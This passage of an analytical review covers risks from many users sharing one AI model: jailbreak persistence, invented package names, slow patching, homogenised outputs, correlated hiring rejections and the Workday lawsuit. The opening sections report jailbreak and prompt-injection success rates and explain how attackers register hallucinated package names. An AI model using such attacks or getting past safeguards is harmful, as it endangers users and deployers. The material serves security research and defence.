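Old jailbreaks usually work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found lower success rates on newer releases, especially among models in the same family. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) developed a new attack, disclosed it to developers, and then tested it and four older attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with 50 harmful requests. The older attacks never succeeded. The new one still worked sometimes, but it was much weaker than against the models tested in May. The test doesn't show whether the disclosure, other updates or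 a better model made the difference.

Newer models don't always resist attacks better, though. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), two types of attack succeeded 2.72% of the time on Claude Fable 5 but 8.19% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1. Hidden instructions from the competition worked less often on Google's Gemini 3 Pro (16%) than on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%), but the *JailBound* prompts worked more often on the newer model (47.5%, compared with 36.2%).

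*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found that attack templates public since at least 2023 still worked on some current models, and that the most effective templates worked on nearly a third of the models tested.

### Invented package names

Programmers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of these names and uploads malicious code under it, anyone who follows the model's recommendation will install that code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, and it doesn't require the attacker to contact the victim or the model's developer.

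In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues checked 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models for packages that do not exist. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these were not shared between models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and DeepSeek's open-weight model was no longer worse than the rest. All five models invented the same 104 names, which appeared 2,699 times in total. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several developers' models at once.

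Choosing another developer's model doesn't reliably avoid the shared names. On average, two models shared 22% of the package names that either one invented. The overlap was highest, at 34%, between models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, while two Claude models shared only 18%. Churilov suggests that the models learned informal package names from the same public tutorials, or that they extend ordinary naming conventions too far. The study didn't test either explanation.

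Smaller models, which many people run on their own computers, can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information cut this to 11.5%. The rate also depends heavily on how the request is worded. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found rates of 0% to 10% on routine programming tasks and 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke invented names.

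So far, few people seem to be registering these names. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. Churilov had also accidentally published the list of names shared by all five models, and it stayed online for six months. People registered 1% of the names on it, the same rate as for unpublished names, but the study was too small to detect less than a roughly tenfold increase. At least 23 of the packages the models recommended had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

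The registries can fix part of this problem without changing any model. PyPI's security team told Churilov that under its rules, only 41 of the PyPI names on an earlier version of the list could still be registered. Blocking an invented name protects the users of every model that generates it, including old copies that nobody will update.

### One repair or thousands

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of a package registry, so stopping them requires repairing the model or the filters around it. The developer of a hosted model can do this once for all deployers. In the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's filters blocked the long prompts used in two older attacks before they reached the model.

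Repairs to the model itself may take longer to reach deployers. Many developers let deployers choose between a dated version, which stays the same, and a general name that points to whichever version is current. When Churilov requested "deepseek-chat", supposedly DeepSeek V3.2, some records from the same period listed the model as V4 Flash. A deployer using a general name may therefore receive a repair immediately without noticing, while one using a dated version has to switch. A deployer that has fine-tuned an older version may have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model.

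The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) adds that people who run a model offline may never hear about one. It also argues that updates by well-meaning users do little good, because an attacker can keep the old version. That is true when attackers misuse their own copies, but a bank that runs a downloaded model behind its chatbot can still protect its customers by replacing the model, provided it learns that a fix exists.

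People who deploy a model often don't receive warnings about its security flaws. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced one Hugging Face model with a known flaw that could let harmful code run when someone opened the model's file. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 models and used it in 82 online applications, but the security warnings appeared only on the original. The study shows how far the risk could spread, but it doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw.

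Many other copies are outside any developer's control. For *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelLABS and its partner Censys scanned the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Over 293 days they found 175,108 that outsiders could reach, in 130 countries, according to TechInformed. The count doesn't show how many were running a model with a known, unrepaired weakness. Some users also disable safeguards deliberately, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically for this purpose.

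None of these studies measured how long a repair takes to reach deployers. The case for hosted models therefore depends on the developer's ability to repair them centrally, and it is weaker if developers are slow to find the flaw or many deployers stay on old versions.

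## Experiments on whether people and AI agents who share a model act alike

A shared model can make its users act alike even when nobody attacks it and none of its answers is wrong. If thousands of people ask one chatbot for a story idea, each may get a good one, but their stories may still be very similar. Researchers have looked for this effect in people who consult a model and in AI agents that make decisions for people.

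### Stories, ideas and toys

In 2024 Doshi and Hauser published an experiment in which some people wrote stories unaided and others could get ideas from a language model. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the model's ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, especially for the least creative writers, but the stories were also more alike because writers stayed close to what the model had offered. *Epitome* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment in Chinese, with writers who received no AI suggestions, one or five. Individual creativity rose again, especially among weaker writers, but the researchers concluded more cautiously that AI may reduce the diversity of the group's stories.

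One of the largest reported effects comes from a study by Lee and Chung (2024), in which people used ChatGPT for everyday creative problems such as thinking of a gift. Meincke and colleagues reanalysed the ideas in 2025 and found that those produced with AI were less varied. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, reports that in the most extreme case, designing a toy, only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas did not overlap with another idea, compared with 100% of the human ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) cautions that Lee and Chung designed their tasks to measure individual creativity, not the diversity of a group's ideas.

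Other studies compare people with an AI model itself, rather than with people using one. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as essays by GPT-4. These results show what might happen if the model replaced human writers, but people who write with its help may keep much of their own variety.

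How much variety people keep seems to depend on what they use the model for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. The AI's ideas made the group's metaphors less diverse, but its refinements did not. Non-native speakers had contributed more variety than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. The AI's ideas also generally raised writers' individual ratings, so each writer had a reason to use them, just as each firm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model had a reason to buy the shared algorithm.

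*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that individual work improved and took less effort with an AI agent, but the group's work became less diverse as more people adopted the same one. Using a more varied set of agents helped preserve diversity, as did having people and agents work together in smaller steps.

An early trial could miss this loss of variety. Suppose two stories differ by 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.3 if the same model helped with both.

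| Share of writers who use the model | Pairs in which both writers used it | Average difference between two stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.498 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.450 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.300 |

Records of real-world activity cover far more people than experiments do, but they make it harder to establish cause. *AI and jobs* describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which feedback from AI analysis tools improved individual play, while players on the platform converged on similar openings. The review reports the same pattern in 67.9 million research papers from 1980 to 2024, with individuals benefiting while the group became less varied.

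The papers can't show that chatbots caused the narrowing, even though they span the arrival of chatbots. The study also counted older forms of machine learning as AI, and the scientists who choose to use AI may already work on popular topics with plenty of data. Comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT's launch would not solve the problem, because research funding and fashions changed over the same years, and no similar group of scientists lacked access to chatbots.

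### Similar answers from rival models

Using different models would restore variety only if the models gave different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, then measured how similar the answers were with software that converts texts into lists of numbers and compares them. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

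In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

Two answers can score above 0.8 even when their ideas differ, because answers to the same request share a subject, vocabulary and format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity does seem to be real. But neither team collected human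 answers to the same requests, so their results don't show how much more varied people's answers would have been.

The teams also disagree about the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. In a larger set of the original team's data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% of answers used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. With 15 newer models, the river's share was 80.5%, and the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. The answers were strongly concentrated on one metaphor, but the models can produce others. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety, so users can get more varied answers without waiting for developers to retrain the models.

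### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether people had begun to adopt language models' mistakes, using Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. It found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models, but this can't be read as a measure of how alike the models are.

Two models' errors can be strongly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so both models' errors subtract the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and pick unrelated probabilities, typically 20 percentage points away from 50%. If half the events happen, the outcomes contribute a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's errors, while the forecasts add only 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/0.29,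 or 0.86.

To test whether the models had influenced people's forecasts, the study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the correct answers. When the study adjusted for the movement towards the correct answers, the crowd had moved only about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between the crowd's and the models' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

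The study therefore found no clear influence, but it could easily have missed one. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to detect it reliably. The second forecast also came within months of ChatGPT's launch, before any of the three models used in the comparison existed.

Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find people deferring to AI. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161. The crowd's forecast is a weighted median, so a minority of members could copy a chatbot without moving it much. People with no forecasting experience might rely on a chatbot far more, but the study has no data on them.

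A further comparison suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate the chances of events in the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with so few subjects the change could easily be due to chance.

### Games that reward a different answer

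In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can avoid the obvious answer, as people can when they want to be different. They gave 301 people and 16 models twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants could give any valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another participant, and the rest were rewarded for differing. People played for real money, while the models were only told of a reward.

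The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other participant | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other participant | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of the same model agreed less than half as often when they were rewarded for differing, but still nearly seven times as often as people did. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. Pairing different models removed most of the excess agreement, so using a second supplier helped more in this game than it usually does on benchmarks.

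A participant can do well in the third task by choosing at random. One who picks a random letter of the alphabet will differ from the other participant 25 times out of 26, whatever the other one picks. In their written reasoning, the models often came up with a sensible plan, such as choosing something obscure, but a copy that follows the same plan can arrive at the same obscure answer.

The models knew enough valid answers to vary their choices more. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time and different models 3%. Giving the models the personal characteristics of the human participants also helped them differ, but people still did better. A deployer that needs varied decisions could have the model list the options and leave the random choice to ordinary software.

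The paper illustrates the possible benefit of such variety with an example of two firms whose AI agents screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can concentrate on CVs or on cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents choose different documents, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if they choose the same one. The example does not show how often real hiring agents would choose the same document, and naming colours is a poor guide to that.

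### A market that pushes back

Agents that start out alike may diverge if prices rise or suppliers run out of capacity. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 companies that each needed to send a load by truck every day for 30 days. For each company, a language model ranked three of up to 20 carriers, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with enough space. Carriers that had to turn loads away raised their prices, and every delivery added to a carrier's customer ratings.

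When every company used OpenAI's model and could see all 20 carriers, three carriers received an average of 79% of first choices on the first day. The top three's share later settled at about 42%, compared with 18% when companies chose at random. The popular carriers filled up, so loads went to others, including new carriers without ratings. Rising prices sped up this shift, but the first day's favourite ended with a similar share when the researchers made prices rise more slowly. The shift was expensive for the companies, since the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their gains from trade halved.

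The platform could prevent much of the crowding by showing how much capacity each carrier had left that day. This reduced the top three's final share from 46% in the comparison runs to 29%, and more than doubled the companies' gains. Dividing the companies among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lowered the share only to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three models favoured the same carrier on the first day, so mixing them did little to spread demand.

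When all the companies used the same model, the top three carriers' final share still depended on who developed the model. With 20 carriers on display, that share reached 51% with Google's model but stayed at or below 31% with Anthropic's. Shorter lists also kept the share down. With OpenAI's model, it rose steeply only when companies could see more than ten carriers.

Agreement on the first day isn't necessarily a fault of the models. In one of the simulated markets, the favourite was the cheapest of the very reliable carriers, and human managers might well have chosen it too, but the simulation had no human group for comparison. The companies' prompts also differed only in their stated priority, such as cost or reliability, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the first day's agreement as an upper limit on how much real companies would agree.

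### Runs on a fund

Crowding is more dangerous when one person's decision gives others a reason to make the same one, as in a bank run. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated this with a mutual fund in *Ex Machina* (2026). They summarised the results for the European Central Bank in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which gives their own views, not the bank's.

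The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can redeem their shares early for a payment of 1. To make each payment, it has to sell assets worth 1.25, which leaves less for everyone else. If W other investors redeem, someone who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

The strength of the economy, θ, ranges from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, 1.0 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 do, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others will do. Redeeming is always better below θ = 0.5, and staying is always better above 0.77.

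The team first filled all 30 roles with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps an estimate of what each choice pays and moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest payment. When the fund always paid, the algorithms coordinated well, all redeeming below about 0.56 and all staying in the fund above it.

The runs occurred when the fund could default. In this version, θ is the probability that investors who stay get paid, but the payment is larger, so staying is worth the same on average as before. At θ = 0.8, an algorithm might correctly estimate that staying is worth 1.6. Five defaults in a row would reduce the estimate to 0.94 (1.6 × 0.9⁵), below the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The chance of that in any given five attempts is about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted for 500,000 rounds. Once an algorithm had switched to redeeming, it seldom tried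 staying again, so it seldom corrected its mistake. Nearly all the algorithms ended up redeeming, even in some strong economies where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

Language models behaved differently. The team used DeepSeek's R1 for all 30 investors, and none redeemed when θ was above 0.77. The possibility of default made almost no difference, because R1 worked out the average payment instead of learning from losses. Between 0.5 and 0.77, some copies redeemed and others stayed, although all had the same instructions. Their written reasoning contained different expectations about the other investors. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming if their estimate fell below a certain level. Copies of one model can thus be more predictable when their information differs than when it is identical.

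Language models are not generally safe from runs. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a broad set of leading models as bank depositors, and the bank failed 77% of the time on average. Letting depositors form coalitions reduced the failure rate to 26%. The two studies used different games and models, so either difference could explain the contrast with R1.

### One model in every role

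A simulation in which one model plays every part can show that a harmful outcome is possible and help identify its cause. Ezaki and colleagues could change what the platform displayed while keeping the model the same, which would be hard in a real freight market. Such simulations are therefore useful for comparing rules, such as one requiring carriers to disclose their capacity.

These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often the outcome would occur. Running thirty copies of R1 shows how R1 behaves with itself, but a real fund's investors would include people and other software, with different instructions and information. Using a single model will often exaggerate how alike the participants are.

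It can also hide a danger. Suppose that, at θ = 0.6, 21 of the 30 investors who can redeem are trial-and-error algorithms that always do so. The other nine would receive at most 0.98 by staying, so they would do better to redeem too, even if a fund made up only of investors like them would be stable. Anand and colleagues leave such mixed populations to future research. A more realistic test would combine several models, as Kim and colleagues did with simulated employers, and would also vary the instructions and include people.

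The few studies of more realistic interactions that Ballestero and colleagues cite had mixed results. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found no evidence that bargaining through AI was more uniform than bargaining between people. Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) found signs of monoculture in cryptocurrency trading, which they attribute to access to generative AI. Incentives may explain the difference, since a buyer and a seller want opposite things, whereas traders who get the same advice may all try to buy at once.

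## Records from systems in use: hiring software and commercial recognition services

Simulated companies and investors can show how a shared model might affect a group. To learn what happened to real people, researchers have to follow the same person across deployers, which a single employer's files don't allow. A vendor that screens applicants for many employers may hold the records they need. One such vendor, pymetrics, gave researchers its data under an agreement that didn't let it veto their findings.

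*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* uses these data, which cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The employers worked in finance, manufacturing, warehousing and eight other industries. Each applicant kept the same ID across all employers, so the researchers could see when the same person was rejected for several positions.

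### How pymetrics screened applicants

An employer that used pymetrics sent its applicants to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 games. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job for the employer and those of random people from its database. The model learned to tell the two groups apart. It then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those who played more like the employees.

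Pymetrics did not recommend applicants who scored below 0.5. This happened to 41.8% of applications on average. The researchers count the lack of a recommendation as a rejection because each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. The researchers could not see what employers did with the recommendations, so some of these applicants may still have got an interview.

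Employers influenced their models mainly by choosing which employees served as examples. The models still had a lot in common, since one company built them all and twelve of the games were the same for every position. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, and 42 of those models served more than one employer.

### Racial disparities hidden in the totals

US regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, a procedure has an adverse impact on a group if it selects members of that group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the software as a whole passes the test. Researchers from pymetrics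 had published a similar result.

The rule is meant for individual jobs, however, and many jobs did not pass. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. For Asian applicants, it was 47 of 883 positions (5.3%). The affected positions tended to be popular, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one with an adverse impact on Black applicants. If the software had recommended everyone who applied to the affected positions at the rate of the most-selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

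Totals can hide such disparities completely. Suppose the software recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one position, and the reverse for another. If each group applies to both positions in equal numbers, the combined rates are equal, although neither position passes the four-fifths test. In the pymetrics data, the disparities mostly ran in one direction, since only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. The totals looked acceptable because most positions passed the test, and combining them with the rest made the overall disparity smaller.

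This matters for audits of any vendor with many customers. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its official example seems to combine data from several employers before calculating the rates, and pymetrics would have passed an audit done that way.

With hundreds of positions to test, some will fail by chance. The 10.6% figure is corrected for this, and without the correction it would be 17.6%. Missing data are harder to correct for. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers think their counts are too low. The percentages could be too high or too low if these applicants differ from those who did.

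A failed test also does not prove illegal discrimination. It can be enough to start an investigation, but an employer may be able to show that its procedure meets a business need and that no procedure with a less discriminatory effect would meet that need as well. The games contained no names, schools or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built.

### People whom every position rejected

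Most people in the data applied to only one position, but about 534,000 applied to two or more. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four, about 10% were not recommended for any. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and 4% of them, or about 21 people, were rejected for all ten.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* compares these systemic rejections with the rate expected if positions made their decisions independently, given the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. Systemic rejections exceeded this baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, an estimated 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected by all four, compared with the actual 10%. For people who applied to ten positions, the estimate is about one in 6,000, compared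 with the actual one in 25.

A gap like this can arise without shared software, simply because some applicants are stronger than others. Suppose that ten employers decide independently, and that half of all applicants are strong and pass each screening 80% of the time, while the weak half pass 20% of the time. Each employer rejects half of its applicants, so the baseline for ten rejections is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. The true figure is 5.4%, because a weak applicant has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing everywhere. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't say how many of the 21 people were good candidates.

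Other causes do come from employers sharing a vendor. Applicants could play pymetrics's games only once every 330 days, and the company reused the results for every position they applied to in that time. If someone played badly because of a headache, that result would have counted in all of those applications. If the employers had used ten separate vendors, the same person would probably have taken other tests on other days.

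The study counts positions, not employers, so a person with ten rejections may have applied for several jobs that one company screened with the same model. Those rejections would still be an obstacle for the applicant, but they would be a weaker example of monoculture than rejections by ten separate companies.

### A comparison with 108 employers

To check whether the baseline is realistic, the researchers applied it to an experiment that Kline, Rose and Walters published in 2022. That team sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US employers between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded which applications led to a callback. Probably only some of the employers screened with algorithms, and those probably used various vendors.

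| Applications sent | Invented applicants | No callbacks, expected if independent | No callbacks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The actual figures differ from the baseline by no more than chance would produce. The researchers conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be particular to screening by a single vendor.

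The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing to employers. Without strong and weak candidates, the study lacked an important cause of repeated rejection. Its results would probably have been close to independence even if real applicants to the same 108 employers faced repeated rejection far more often. Each invented applicant also varied slightly between applications, because the pymetrics researchers treated résumés as one person's if they matched on details such as name, race and education, even though the home address changed with the location of the job.

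The experiment does show that the baseline predicts accurately when applicants are similar and employers decide separately. A fairer test of the single-vendor explanation would follow real people who applied both to employers that shared a vendor and to employers that didn't.

### Would more applications have helped?

The pymetrics models always gave the same score for the same game results, so the company could calculate how applicants would have scored for jobs they never applied for. This is impossible with human recruiters. At the researchers' request, the company used 495 models to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and produced usable results for 939 applicants.

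Each of the 939 people would have received a recommendation from at least one model. The least successful person passed 52 of the 495 models, or 11%. Someone with that pass rate who applied to ten of the models at random would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten.

Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version that limited each person to models sharing at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced. This gave the average person 145 possible models, compared with the 1.23 they had actually faced. The researchers drew different numbers of models at random from each person's options and counted how many people were rejected by every model drawn. The rate of this systemic rejection fell below 0.1% after 25 applications with the actual models, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

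On these figures, the software did not shut anyone out of every job, but some people would have needed many more applications to get past it. Getting past it would only have put them in the pool that recruiters considered. The figure of 25 is uncertain because 0.1% of 939 is about one person, and a sample with a few more people like the one who passed 52 models could have raised it noticeably. Only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants had even 20 pymetrics applications on record, though applicants may have applied to many other employers through other systems.

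The 555 models were classifiers that pymetrics trained on game results, not language models or products built on them, and the records end in the month after ChatGPT's launch. Employers that screen résumés with the same base model may share identical parameters, which pymetrics's clients did not, but their inputs can differ more because an applicant can send each employer a different résumé and each employer can write its own prompt. The pymetrics study is good evidence that one vendor's customers can reject the same people more often than chance would predict, but its percentages don't apply to newer software.

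### Nine commercial recognition services

Products from rival companies can also fail the same people, as Toups and colleagues found in their earlier audit of commercial services. They used HAPI, a collection of results from another team that had tested the services on the same eleven datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. Services from Google, Amazon and Baidu judged whether a text was positive or negative, services from Google, Microsoft and Face++ named the emotion on a face, and services from Google, Microsoft and IBM recognised spoken commands. The audit shows how these nine products on the market behaved on research datasets, but not how often they failed real users.

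Toups and colleagues arranged the results for each dataset in a failure matrix, with a row for every input and a column for every service. The share of failures in a column is that service's error rate, the figure companies usually publish. The table compares the independence baseline with the actual rate of systemic failure on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, expected if independent | All three wrong, actual |
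|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotions (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Reviews (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than the baseline rate. The rate of systemic failure, in which all three fail, was often about half the error rate of the most accurate service. In those cases, a customer who noticed the most accurate service's mistakes and tried the other two could have corrected only about half of them, because both of the others failed on the rest.

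### Which mistakes the companies fixed

HAPI covered three years, so Toups and colleagues could also see who benefited when a service improved. They examined every case where a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, inputs that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes the service could have corrected, but only 10% of the improvement.

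Amazon's service for judging texts is an extreme example. Its error rate on the WAIMAI reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but the number of reviews that Amazon, Baidu and Google all misjudged did not change. Amazon corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both rivals got wrong, but began to misjudge 78 others that they also got wrong. Almost two-thirds of its corrections were on reviews that both rivals already judged correctly.

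When a service's error rate falls, people who have no alternative may benefit less than the overall figure suggests. Suppose a service makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 270 are systemic failures, meaning its rivals get the same inputs wrong. If it corrects 200 mistakes but only 20 of them are systemic failures, its total errors fall by 20% while systemic failures fall by only 7%, to 250. A developer that tracks only its own error rate wouldn't see this difference.

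### Hard cases and shared weaknesses

As with benchmark questions, some of the joint failures may occur because the inputs are hard, and results on those inputs would also be the last to improve. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust their baseline for difficulty. They argue that an input can be hard for one kind of system and easy for another, and that a person whom every service fails suffers the same harm whether or not the input was hard. That is a good reason to count all systemic failures, but it doesn't show how many of them a different kind of system could prevent.

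They examined difficulty separately. Ten people had labelled each photograph in FER+, and the services failed together more often when those people disagreed about the emotion. But all three services also failed on some photographs that most or all of the ten labelled the same way, so ambiguity explains at most part of the overlap.

In another analysis, Toups and colleagues assumed that services fail independently but that some inputs are harder for all of them. To match the data, about a quarter of the inputs had to have around 3.5 times the average error rate, values they call quite extreme. A service with a 15.6% error rate, like the best one on FER+, would then make errors on about 55% of the hardest quarter and 3% of the rest. That doesn't seem impossible for a collection of faces in which some expressions are obvious and others aren't. The analysis makes it less likely that difficulty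 explains all of the overlap, but doesn't rule it out.

Medical data allow a better check, because a laboratory test can establish the right answer. Toups and colleagues used 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had classified as malignant or benign, and compared two well-known diagnostic models with two dermatologists. Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, the dermatologists even more so than the models. On photographs that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together almost exactly as often as independent models would. In this dataset, many of the models' shared failures were on lesions that experts also found hard.

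The results by skin tone suggest another cause. On the darkest skin, the two models were wrong together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline, while on the lightest they were wrong together slightly less often. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin tone. For patients with dark skin, a second opinion from the other model would have been less useful than one would expect from its error rate alone. The study used 656 photographs and two models, one of them from 2017, so it can't establish how common this is in clinics today.

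### What *Mobley v. Workday* has disclosed

A lawsuit against the software company Workday concerns a much larger set of hiring records. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and been rejected every time. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the United States District Court for the Northern District of California, let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age-discrimination claim. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes two documents that Workday filed in November.

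The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. For its 2025 order, the allegations only had to be plausible. In June 2026 it allowed claims under California law to go ahead, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. In July it refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. At a hearing in March 2027, the court will consider whether the applicants can continue to sue as a group.

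The case shows how many people such a platform can affect. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in dispute, which began in September 2020. In 2024 alone, applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday and employers made more than 27 million offers. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, attributes these figures to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness.

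The 2024 figures amount to roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had that chance at every job, and the outcomes were independent, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 3,000. With a 3% chance at each job, which is plausible for competitive posts, it would be about 1 in 20. One person's history can't show which figure is right. People with unusually long runs of rejection are also the most likely to sue, so their experiences are a poor guide to everyone else's. The pymetrics study avoided this problem because it included everybody who applied.

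Other disclosures show that employers on the same platform don't necessarily share a model. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. One of these features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. Employers can turn it on or off. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs' statements concern 112 employers that had turned on at least one of the three features and nearly 500 that had not. If those numbers are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the disputed features, and an estimate of monoculture based on the number of Workday's customers would be much too high.

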